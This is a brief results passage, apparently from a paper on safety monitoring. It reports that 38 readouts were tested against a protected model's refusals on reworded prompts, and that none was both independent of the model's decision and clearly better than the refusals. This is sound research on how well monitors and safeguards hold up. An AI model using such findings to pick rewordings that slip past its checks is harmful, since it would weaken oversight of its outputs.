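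On the full set of reworded prompts, the 38 readouts fell into two groups. Those with a coupling of 0.18 or less gained at most three points over the protected model's refusals, and those with a coupling of 0.25 or more gained between four and ten. No readout was both largely independent of the model's decision and clearly better than its refusals.
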